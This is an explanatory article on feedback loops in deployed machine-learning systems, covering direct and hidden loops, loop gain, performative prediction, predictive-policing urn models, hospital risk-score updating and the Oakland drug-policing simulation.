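# Direct and hidden feedback loops in deployed learning systems

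## What feedback loops in learning systems are

A learning system has a feedback loop when a model's outputs affect the data on which its operators later train or evaluate it. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the source of its training examples, but this assumption often fails once the model is in use. A lender's model, for example, influences who gets a loan and therefore whose repayments the lender can observe. Similarly, a video site's model influences what people watch. When the operators train the next version on these repayment or viewing records, they fit it partly to the effects of the previous version.

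### The cycle of a deployed model

To predict defaults, a lender collects records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income and credit score, and a label, which is the outcome to predict, in this case whether the borrower defaulted. Training means fitting a function from the features to the labels. For a new applicant, the function returns a prediction, such as a 12 per cent chance of default, which the lender uses to make a decision. In the simplest decision rule that Baumann (2025) describes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, everyone whose predicted risk is below a single threshold gets the loan. Months later, the lender records who repaid, adds those cases to the dataset and retrains the model, which means fitting it again on data that include the period of its own use. Retraining is the normal way to keep a model current, and as Hardt (2026) points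 out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, it also closes the loop between model and data.

A learning system has a feedback loop only if its decisions affect the data it later uses. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems from engineering. If the same cases entered a lender's training data whatever the lender decided, and the decisions changed nothing else that the model uses, the system would accumulate data without forming a loop.

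Operators commonly judge such a model by its false positive rate, AUC and calibration. A false positive is a negative case that the model marks as positive, which here means an applicant who would repay but is flagged as a future defaulter. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model marks as positive. If 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay and the model flags 90 of those 900, the rate is 10 per cent. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about a fifth of the borrowers given a 20 per cent chance of default do default. A model can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every probability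 is half what it should be.

All of these measures depend on recorded outcomes, so a loop can corrupt the evaluation as well as the training. If the lender refuses everyone the model flags, nobody finds out which of them would have repaid, so the false positive rate measured on completed loans is zero, whatever the true rate is.

Concept drift is any change over time in the relation between inputs and outcomes, whatever its cause. For example, a financial crisis causes concept drift when borrowers with the same income and credit score start to default more often. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish performative drift, the part of the change that the deployed model causes. A chart of rising error looks the same whether the model or something else caused the drift.

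### Direct and hidden loops

The usual division of feedback loops into direct and hidden comes from engineers at Google. The workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014) listed hidden feedback loops among the maintenance problems that teams create when they build learning systems quickly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) defined both direct and hidden loops.

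In a direct loop, as Sculley and colleagues describe it, a model influences which data it will later be trained on. The theoretically correct remedy is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options it does not currently rate best in order to learn how they perform. Such algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of options in real products, and teams commonly use ordinary supervised learning instead. Sculley and colleagues suggest reducing the effect by randomising some decisions (exploration) or by keeping some cases free of the model's influence (a holdout set).

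In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. Suppose one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. Improving the product model changes which reviews users click. The review model then retrains on those clicks, and its new choices change how users respond to the products. The two systems need not share code or an owner. For example, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model can change how a rival's model bids and buys. Systems can also become linked unintentionally when one team logs its model's predictions and another team feeds that log into its own system without telling the first. Any loop is harder to spot if its owners rarely update the model, because the effect then builds up slowly.

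Later writers use "hidden" more broadly. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, apply the term to a single model whose environment comes to depend on it. Their example is a model that predicts house prices and learns from purchases it recommended. The more people use the predictions, and the more closely they follow them, the more the sales data reflect earlier predictions.

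The wider sense is more useful. A hidden feedback loop is one in which a system's actions change people, institutions or other systems, and those changes later affect the system's training or evaluation. The web page with two models fits this definition because, for the product model's owners, the review model is another part of the world that reacts. The single-model and two-model cases are difficult in practice for the same reason: part of the loop runs outside the operator's own data pipeline. An engineer who traced every house sale to its origin would find nothing wrong, because someone really did buy the house at that price.

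A direct feedback loop is one in which a model's outputs select, label or become its own future training data. The Google definition describes selection. A loop can also form when a model's guesses serve as labels for its next version, or when a language model's text ends up in the next training set.

A single recommender can contain both direct and hidden feedback loops. A video site trains its model on clicks, and users can click only on what the site shows them. A video that the model ranks low gets few clicks, so the model has little evidence for ranking it higher. This loop is direct, and it would operate even if users' tastes never changed. A hidden loop arises if the recommender changes those tastes. Someone who is shown a steady stream of political videos may come to want more of them, and their later clicks then reflect a real preference that the recommender helped create. The two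 loops look alike in the click log. Showing a random selection of videos would help with the direct loop by revealing how users respond to videos the model had neglected, but it would not remove the hidden loop's effect, because the recommender has already influenced the tastes being measured.

### A borderline case

A hospital model whose warnings change patients' outcomes is harder to classify as direct or hidden. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital soon after discharge. A high estimate triggers a follow-up visit, the visit keeps the patient well, and the hospital records no readmission. This could be called a direct loop because it involves one model and one hospital, and the warning has altered the label that the next version will train on.

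A loop is direct if the model's outputs would change the next training set even if they had no effect on any person or institution. Otherwise, it is hidden. The readmission model's loop is hidden because the warning changed the patient's health and the hospital then recorded that change correctly. If the hospital instead checked only flagged patients for later admissions elsewhere, the records would differ even if no patient fared any better or worse, and the loop would be direct. The first case is an example of outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a person changes that person's own outcome. The concept belongs to performative prediction, the mathematical study of predictions that change the data distribution they target.

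### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating loops

A loop is self-defeating (some of the literature says "self-negating") when a prediction prompts action that makes the predicted result less likely, as the readmission warning did. In a self-fulfilling loop, the prediction makes the result more likely, or more often recorded. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the readmission model with one that predicts death, where a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Outside medicine, Hardt gives the examples of recommendations, which users click because the model ranked them highly, and traffic predictions, which send so many drivers to the recommended route that they jam it. He traces the idea to work on economic forecasting from 1928.

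Both directions mislead an operator who looks only at accuracy. Suppose 100 discharged patients each have a 30 per cent risk of readmission, and follow-up visits halve it. The hospital records 15 readmissions, so a model that predicted 30 looks badly calibrated, although it was right about what would have happened without the visits. Retraining lowers the estimate to 15 per cent. If the staff read that as low risk and cancel the visits, readmissions return to 30 per 100 patients. With the mortality model, deaths that follow the withdrawal of treatment appear to confirm the prediction, and retraining on them raises the estimated risk for similar patients.

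A feedback loop may or may not be self-fulfilling, whether it is direct or hidden. For example, a model that sends police patrols to a neighbourhood creates a direct, self-fulfilling loop. Officers record the crimes they are present to see, so crime records there will increase even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Many writers instead call loops "positive" or "negative", but Pagan and colleagues give good reason to avoid these words. In engineering, a positive loop amplifies its input and a negative one dampens it, but elsewhere the words often mean welcome and unwelcome. One survey they cite uses "negative" for the loop in which prison cuts people off from finance and so raises reoffending, which an engineer would call positive. The label also doesn't determine whether an error will grow without limit. That depends first on the loop gain, which is how much a one-unit change in today's output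 changes the next output through the loop.

Feedback loops can also be useful. Operators retrain a model so that it can learn from results, and a lender that never looked at its defaults would keep repeating the same mistakes. Control engineers build feedback into machines on purpose. Problems arise when operators fit a model to records it helped produce as if those records were independent evidence.

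### Where a decision re-enters the system

Pagan and colleagues classify loops more finely, by which part of the decision process a decision later changes. They checked their classification against 24 papers, many of them about fairness. The last column of the table applies the rule from the hospital case.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be assessed | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Hidden |
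| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinion | Hidden |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics that serve as inputs | A repaid loan raises a credit score; viewing history depends on what a site chose to show | Hidden for the credit score, direct for the viewing history |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely | Hidden |
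| ML model | Which cases enter the training or validation data | A lender learns about repayment only from approved applicants | Direct |

In the sampling loop, people leave, which creates a gap in the training data, and the operator may have no record of their leaving. Because the gap is the visible effect, the loop is easy to mistake for a direct one. The outcome loop closes only if the lender later uses the altered outcomes, for instance in retraining. Several loops can run at once, and lending can contain all five. In some loops, people also act strategically. For example, an applicant may open extra credit lines to improve the recorded features without becoming better able to repay.

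The five types of loop also affect different biases. Sampling and ML model loops can affect representation bias, in which the data no longer resemble the population. Individual loops can affect historical bias, in which the data describe people accurately but reflect the effects of earlier unfair decisions on them. Feature and outcome loops affect measurement bias, a gap between the recorded quantity and what it is meant to represent.

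Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users, one item and two groups, and switched on one loop at a time. In the sampling run, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. In the outcome run, each decision shifted the chance of a click by 20 per cent, and the predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest on a scale from 0 to 1. In the feature run, by contrast, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and new clicks eventually removed the error. Pagan and colleagues programmed the users' reactions themselves, so the runs don't show how real audiences behave, but they do show that a loop doesn't have to make bias worse.

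### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Tests on a fixed dataset before release cannot show which of these effects a system will have. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for analysing long-term fairness, therefore models the environment together with the learning system, and allows for an operator who observes only part of that environment. Mathematical models of this interaction show what must follow if their assumptions hold. Simulations show that a mechanism can produce an effect under rules the programmer chose, and how the effect varies with those rules. A controlled experiment, which retrains real models or exposes real people to them, can establish a cause, but only for the arrangement tested. Field measurements show the size of a pattern in practice, but without cases free of the model's influence they rarely separate the loop's effect from other causes. An incident report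 can document that something went wrong at least once, but usually not how often it happens or how much of the harm came from the loop.

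## Mathematical models of when an error grows, settles or fades

### Loop gain

The simplest model of a feedback loop has one output, which the operator updates once per round:

next output = a + b × last output

Here a is the base value, which the data would give if the model did not influence them, and b is the loop gain. When b is between 0 and 1, the output settles at a/(1 − b).

The course of an error depends on whether its cause persists. Suppose a glitch makes a video site overestimate an audience by e in a single round. The error is then b × e in the next round, b² × e in the one after that, and so on. After five rounds, about 3 per cent of the error remains if b = 0.5, and 59 per cent if b = 0.9. If a counting bug instead adds e to the data in every round, each new error adds to what is left of the earlier ones, and the total approaches e + be + b²e + … = e/(1 − b).

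For b = 0.5, a bug that adds one unit of error per round produces errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in the first four rounds, and the error approaches 2. For b = 0.9, the errors are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and they approach 10, but the error takes 22 rounds to reach 9. A team that retrains monthly and checks after a quarter would find an error of 2.71 and could easily mistake it for the full effect. When b is close to 1, small increases in it greatly raise the final error, which is 20 for b = 0.95 and 100 for b = 0.99.

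If b = 1, a single mistake never fades, and one repeated every round makes the total error grow by e each time, without limit. If b is above 1, even a single mistake grows exponentially. Self-defeating loops have a negative gain, so errors change sign from round to round. These errors fade if b is between −1 and 0 and grow if b is below −1.

All of this assumes that b stays constant, which is reasonable for small changes but wrong for large ones, because click rates cannot exceed 100 per cent and audiences are finite. A gain above 1 is therefore better for describing how runaway growth begins than for predicting the level at which it stops.

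In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon set their prices in a feedback loop with a gain above 1. The biologist Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his lab who was trying to buy an out-of-print textbook found two new copies, each priced at well over a million dollars. Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if someone ordered it.

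The gain of the whole loop is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268. Both prices therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. They peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and the next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23. By 23 April it was back up to $237.19, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011). Both programs applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the example shows how to calculate a loop's gain. It also shows why both rules have to be examined together, since profnath's factor was below 1 and its rule alone could not have revealed the problem.

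### Police patrols as draws from an urn

In a learning system, the gain can come from where the data are collected. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The district with more recorded incidents is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and only the patrolled district can add a new record.

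Take equal crime rates and one old record in each district. Days on which the officer finds nothing change nothing, so only the new records matter. One possible run is this:

| New record | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| A | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The split has no tendency to return to 50:50. At two records to one, the next record comes from A with probability 2/3, which raises A's share to 3/4, and from B with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. A's expected share is therefore still 2/3. On average, a deviation from 50:50 carries over unchanged from round to round, which is a gain of 1. Each new record moves the split less than the last because the urn already holds more records, so the split eventually settles at a value that depends on chance in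 the early draws.

Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final split follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With large starting counts, the final split stays close to the starting one. In the records Lum and Isaac compiled for a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, the two districts with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn starts with those counts and both districts have identical crime rates, the first district's long-run share of patrols is about 62 per cent, give or take three points. The police do not learn in either case that the districts are the same.

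Now suppose A has a crime rate of 10 per cent per visit and B 11 per cent. With patrols split evenly, B supplies 52.4 per cent of new records (0.11 out of 0.21), which draws more patrols to B. With 60 per cent of patrols, B supplies 62.3 per cent of new records, and with 90 per cent it supplies 90.8 per cent. B's share of new records always exceeds its current share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100 per cent with certainty. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime rates would give B 52.4 per cent.

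The often-quoted comparison of 10 and 11 per cent is right about the direction of the loop but gives a poor idea of its speed, because the proof concerns the limit, which is very far off when the rates are this close. In the basic urn, B's records grow roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, because B's rate is 1.1 times A's. From 100 records each, the split needs about 14,000 new records to reach 60:40 and several trillion to reach 90:10. If B's rate were twice A's, about 9,000 would be enough for 90:10. Forgetting also speeds up the loop, since old records slow changes in the split. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each round, using the Oakland starting counts and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district, which should have had 56.7 per cent of them.

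To correct this, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. Suppose 90 per cent of 1,000 patrols go to A and both districts have a crime rate of 10 per cent. The police find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. They keep a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In general, A's new records arrive in proportion to (A's share × A's rate × B's share) and B's in proportion to (B's share × B's rate × A's share). Both products contain the two shares, so the ratio of new records equals the ratio of true crime rates. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol probability, a method survey statisticians have long used, makes the same correction without discarding data. Either way, the police must know the probability of each patrol and must sometimes visit both districts.

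Residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports add balls of both colours every day. This stops the runaway but leaves an error, which grows with the weight on discoveries. With true rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the urn formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols if reports and discoveries have equal weight and both match those rates. That is only 1.2 points too many. If reports have a tenth of the weight, B gets 62 per cent. With the Oakland rates and equal weights, the first district gets about 60 per cent instead of 56.7. To remove the error, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents and count residents' reports in full, including those from the unvisited district.

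The runaway depends on the assumption that unvisited districts generate no records. This is fairly realistic for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking, but much less so for burglaries, which victims report. The correction depends on the stronger assumption that discoveries and reports both track true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and say their correction might then fail. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, they leave less of it to record, which partly counteracts the loop.

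### Performative prediction

The urn describes one institution with one rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets up a theory for any model whose deployment changes its data. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes after the operator deploys the model with parameters θ. This distribution can change with θ, whereas ordinary machine learning treats it as fixed.

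In this theory, retraining is called repeated risk minimisation. The operator deploys a model, collects data from D(θ), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys them and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, which means it is the best fit to the data it brings about.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. The three quantities have these meanings:

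- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or the parameters change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum. In a sharply curved bowl the lowest point stays nearly put when the data shift a little. In a flat one it can slide a long way.

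Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two models differ by some distance, their retrained successors differ by at most εβ/γ times that distance. This ratio, εβ/γ, is an upper bound on the loop gain. If the ratio is 0.6, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance to the stable model to under 1 per cent of its initial value.

If any one of the conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one counterexample, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature, and the retrained parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data. In another, the outcome is always 1 when the prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. These are worst cases, and a particular system with a ratio above 1 may still converge because its true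 gain can be well below the bound.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it, and they use a coin flip to show how this differs from stability. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. Retraining gives θ = μ + ε × (previous θ), the same recursion as for loop gain, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

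With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts a 63.3 per cent chance of heads when x is 1, which matches how often heads come up. The optimal model predicts 70 per cent, but heads come up 65 per cent of the time, so it is badly calibrated. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2300 against 0.2322) because its stronger prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the coin were a person, the optimal model would have made that person more predictable. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether people end up better off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors whose forecasts no efficient test can tell apart from the outcomes they helped to shape, then examines whether such predictors are valuable at all.

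When influence is weak, the distinction between stable and optimal models matters little. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by a quantity proportional to ε/γ. Most of the theory's reassuring results therefore depend on a small ε and a smooth response. Institutions often violate the smoothness assumption by acting on a threshold. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, a small change in a prediction that crosses the cutoff changes that pupil's prospects abruptly.

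### When the model's influence is strong

Most work from 2025 and 2026 tries to avoid assuming that influence is weak. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call that assumption "patently false in practice".

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that a cleverer algorithm will not, in general, find the stable model where plain retraining fails. Once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to a precision matching that excess is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists think has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. They also prove, without relying on any unproven hardness assumption, that any method that repeatedly fits models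 needs exponentially many fits in the worst case. Both results concern the hardest problems of this kind, and real systems may be much easier.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that an operator who chooses at random among a collection of models can always reach a stable mixture, however people respond. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. To reach one, the operator can use any "no-regret" learning algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture consists of all the models the algorithm deployed.

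In the threshold example, suppose the operator starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. The first outcome is 1, so the next prediction is 1. The second outcome is 0, so the prediction falls to their average, 1/2. The predictions continue 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2. Outcomes still flip between 0 and 1, but any advantage a fixed prediction has over 1/2 across the whole record shrinks toward zero as the record grows. Old data also helps in the original setting. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one.

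The drawback is the number of deployments required. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo cut the requirement from a power of 1/ε to roughly d × log(1/ε), where ε now stands for the permitted error and d for the number of parameters. They also prove that, for small errors, no method can do much better in the worst case. For a model with 100 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives a few hundred deployments before constants, which would take the platform many years. The number would be impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters, and the theorem assumes a convex loss, which such networks do not have. The result also assumes that the same model always brings about the same data, but public tastes and competitors usually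 change in that time. The guarantee in the paper on online algorithms is less restrictive, because it also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

Hardt instead assumes a linear response. In his example, a video site displays videos with high predicted watch time more prominently, so average watch time equals a stable signal, such as video quality, plus β times the predicted watch time. (This β is a loop gain, not a measure of smoothness.) Retraining diverges if β is above 1. Hardt adds a penalty δ on the squared size of the predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, which lowers the gain to β/(1 + δ).

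Suppose β = 3 and δ = 6, with quality and watch time measured relative to the site's average. The gain is then 3/7, and the predictions settle at a quarter of each video's quality. They rank the videos correctly even though the model's influence has three times the weight of quality. But actual watch time is 1.75 times quality, which is seven times the prediction. Anagnostides and colleagues object to heavy regularisation in general because it can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

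In this example, though, the equilibrium it avoids is undesirable. The stable model of the unpenalised loop predicts −0.5 times quality. A video of quality 1 gets a prediction of −0.5, and its watch time is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, as predicted. The predictions would be perfectly accurate, but the site would rank its videos from worst to best. Because the gain is 3, retraining would reach this model only if it started there.

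Hardt's result depends on some part of the outcome being independent of the model. That is plausible for watch time, since people abandon bad videos however prominent they are. It is less plausible that the response stays linear at a gain of 3. The linear model is useful in practice because three successive models are enough to calculate β, provided nothing else changed between them.

### Replacing a risk score that already drives treatment

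In medicine the loop is often self-defeating. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a hospital adopts a newer risk score to replace one that doctors already act on.

Analysts fit a first score to patients' characteristics and outcomes before any score is in use, so it estimates risk under ordinary care. The hospital gives it to doctors, who treat the patients it flags. A year later, analysts fit a second score to the same kind of data, with characteristics recorded before treatment and outcomes recorded after it. The second score correctly estimates risk for patients whose doctors are using the first. But the hospital then replaces the first score with the second, so doctors no longer work under the conditions in which the second was correct. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. The readmission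 model would fail in this way if retraining lowered its estimates and the staff then cancelled the follow-up visits.

Repeated updating makes the score swing. Suppose patients have an untreated risk of 60 per cent, and treatment lowers the risk by half a point for every point of the score. The first score is 60, so treatment brings the risk down to 30, which becomes the next score. Doctors then treat less, and the risk rises to 45. The next scores are 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they eventually settle at 40. The loop gain here is −0.5. If it were −1, with treatment removing a full point of risk per point of score, the scores would alternate between 60 and 0 for ever. Liley and colleagues prove that if a higher score always brings more treatment, there is exactly one value at which the score matches the risk it produces. If the gain at that value is −1 or lower, scores that start elsewhere never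 reach it and end up alternating between two values.

Better modelling does not prevent this, and a better model can even appear less accurate than the one it replaces. Liley and colleagues construct an example in which the first score is crude and gives every patient a risk of either 20 or 73.3 per cent, with an average error of 0.124. The second score is a logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the true risk. Its error would be 0.056 without treatment, but is 0.197 when it is fitted to data from patients treated according to the first score. Treatment changes abruptly where the crude score jumps between its two values, and the smooth curve of the logistic regression cannot fit that change. A hospital comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the worse method. Liley and colleagues advise fitting both kinds of model to the same recent data and comparing the results before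 concluding that the older method is better.

The example proves that the reversal can happen, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about real hospitals. In the example, treatment moves a patient's alterable risk factor by well over one standard deviation. For patients rated low-risk, it moves the factor in the harmful direction, on the assumption that care is redistributed from them to others.

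Even a score that settles may waste treatment. Liley and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of patient, in which the settled score leaves an average risk of 42.8 per cent. A score that concentrates the same total treatment on the high-risk type lowers the average risk to 42.3 per cent. The gain is small, but it shows that accurate prediction and good use of treatment are separate goals.

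They also consider keeping the old scores when adding new ones, so that doctors act on the first score, then the second, and so on. Each score then stays valid for the stage of treatment at which analysts fitted it. In a simplified version of the model, this brings everyone towards the same level of risk, though the cost may be enormous, and for some plausible treatment responses the scores behave chaotically.

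The conclusion depends on analysts fitting each score to the latest data while ignoring what doctors did in response to the previous score. Hospitals record treatments, so analysts could in principle account for them. Liley and colleagues consider this often impractical because it requires either a full model of how doctors respond or measurements of patients before and after doctors intervene. The model also assumes that every patient with a high score gets more treatment, which is less realistic because doctors overlook or overrule scores. This lowers the gain and makes endless swings less likely, but the bias remains if treatment has any effect.

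### A model of the whole error distribution

Veprikov and colleagues follow the entire distribution of a model's prediction errors (the gaps between recorded and predicted values), whereas the models so far follow a single number or a set of parameters. Each round of sampling, training, predicting and recording turns the current distribution into the next, and they study the limit of this sequence.

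Veprikov and colleagues' main theorem gives two possible limits for the distribution of errors. Either the errors concentrate around zero until the distribution is a single spike, known as a Dirac delta, or they spread out until no bounded range holds any noticeable share of them, a limit the researchers call the zero distribution. The outcome depends on a scale factor, ψ, which changes from round to round. In the simplest case, the errors in each round are the original errors divided by the current ψ, so an original standard deviation of 5 becomes 0.5 when ψ is 10. If ψ grows without limit, the errors concentrate, and if it shrinks to zero, they spread. If ψ settles at a value in between, the distribution stops changing.

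When the updating procedure stays the same from round to round, ψ must take successive powers of a fixed number, such as 2, 4, 8. Errors then shrink or grow by a constant factor each round, and that factor is the loop gain.

The spike is the more deceptive of the two limits because the model's measured error falls to zero, which an operator would normally welcome. Veprikov and colleagues produced it with a simulated regression problem of 2,000 records. They varied "usage", the probability that a prediction influences the recorded outcome, and "adherence", which sets how widely outcomes scatter around the prediction. Confusingly, a higher adherence value means that users follow the prediction less closely. When every outcome was influenced and there was no scatter, each new record matched the model's prediction exactly, and the errors vanished. In the house-price case, every sale would take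 place at exactly the predicted price, so the model would appear perfect even though its predictions had no remaining connection to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

When predictions influenced every outcome and the adherence value was 3, the errors spread. Each round's outcomes scattered more widely than the model's current error, which raised the measured error and widened the scatter in the next round. When predictions influenced only a tenth of outcomes and the adherence value was 0.9, the distribution hardly changed.

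The work builds on earlier papers by Khritankov, one of its three authors. In 2021 he conjectured that a positive feedback loop exists whenever a round of retraining brings the measures of prediction quality closer together, and the theorem supports this for errors that concentrate. In 2023 he proved sufficient conditions for such a loop and proposed a way to measure them in practice. According to Fybish and Susnjak, he also argued that these loops cause concept drift over time and that their effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while.

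The theorem assumes much of what it concludes. It requires the error distribution to stay beneath a curve that itself narrows or flattens, and the limit follows almost directly from that requirement. It does not derive the behaviour of ψ from usage and adherence, so an operator who knows both still could not tell from the theorem which limit applies. That link comes from the simulations, which cover two synthetic datasets and three ways of fitting a linear regression. Full usage is also an extreme assumption, since most markets include buyers who never see the prediction.

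## Simulations of police patrols, recommender systems and hospitals

Many of the standard claims about feedback loops come from simulations published between 2016 and 2023. Most of these simulations share a design. Researchers start with real records, or with synthetic people whose tastes they have set. They add a response rule, which is an assumption about how predictions change what people do and what gets recorded. Then they train a model, apply the rule to its predictions, add the resulting records to the data and retrain, repeating the cycle for ten to several hundred rounds.

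Researchers running a simulation know facts that no police force or hospital can know, such as which crimes nobody saw and which patients would have lived without a warning. They can therefore check a model against the truth as well as against records that it has influenced. They can also rerun the simulation with the response rule switched off. If the two runs are otherwise identical, the difference in their results is the effect of the loop. Several well-known studies lack such a control run or use one that differs in other ways too.

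### Drug crime in Oakland

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. Lum summarised the study for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They took the Oakland police's drug records and ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crime will occur. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give its formula. The algorithm divides the city into a grid and predicts the rate of crime in each cell:

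predicted rate = μ + sum over past events of θω × e^(−ω × time since the event)

Here μ is the cell's baseline rate, θ is the total number of expected crimes that each recorded crime adds over time, and ω sets how fast this effect fades. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω. The formula gives equal weight to crimes that patrols discover and crimes that residents report.

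Before any retraining, the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, because most of the recorded drug crimes were there. Lum and Isaac used census data and a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. By that estimate, drug use was much more widespread than the police records suggested. The comparison shows that biased records produced biased predictions, which would have been a problem even if the police had used the algorithm for a single day.

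They assumed that patrols would find additional crime in the places the algorithm chose, and they fed those discoveries back as new records. The algorithm then recommended the same places more and more strongly. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), this would happen even if the records had been representative at the start. The result depends on patrols adding to the records wherever they go, which also drives the urn model, and not on the estimates of drug use.

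Some critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. Because people at parties and nightclubs are often away from home, Lum's reply supports a rough map of drug use better than an exact comparison of neighbourhoods.

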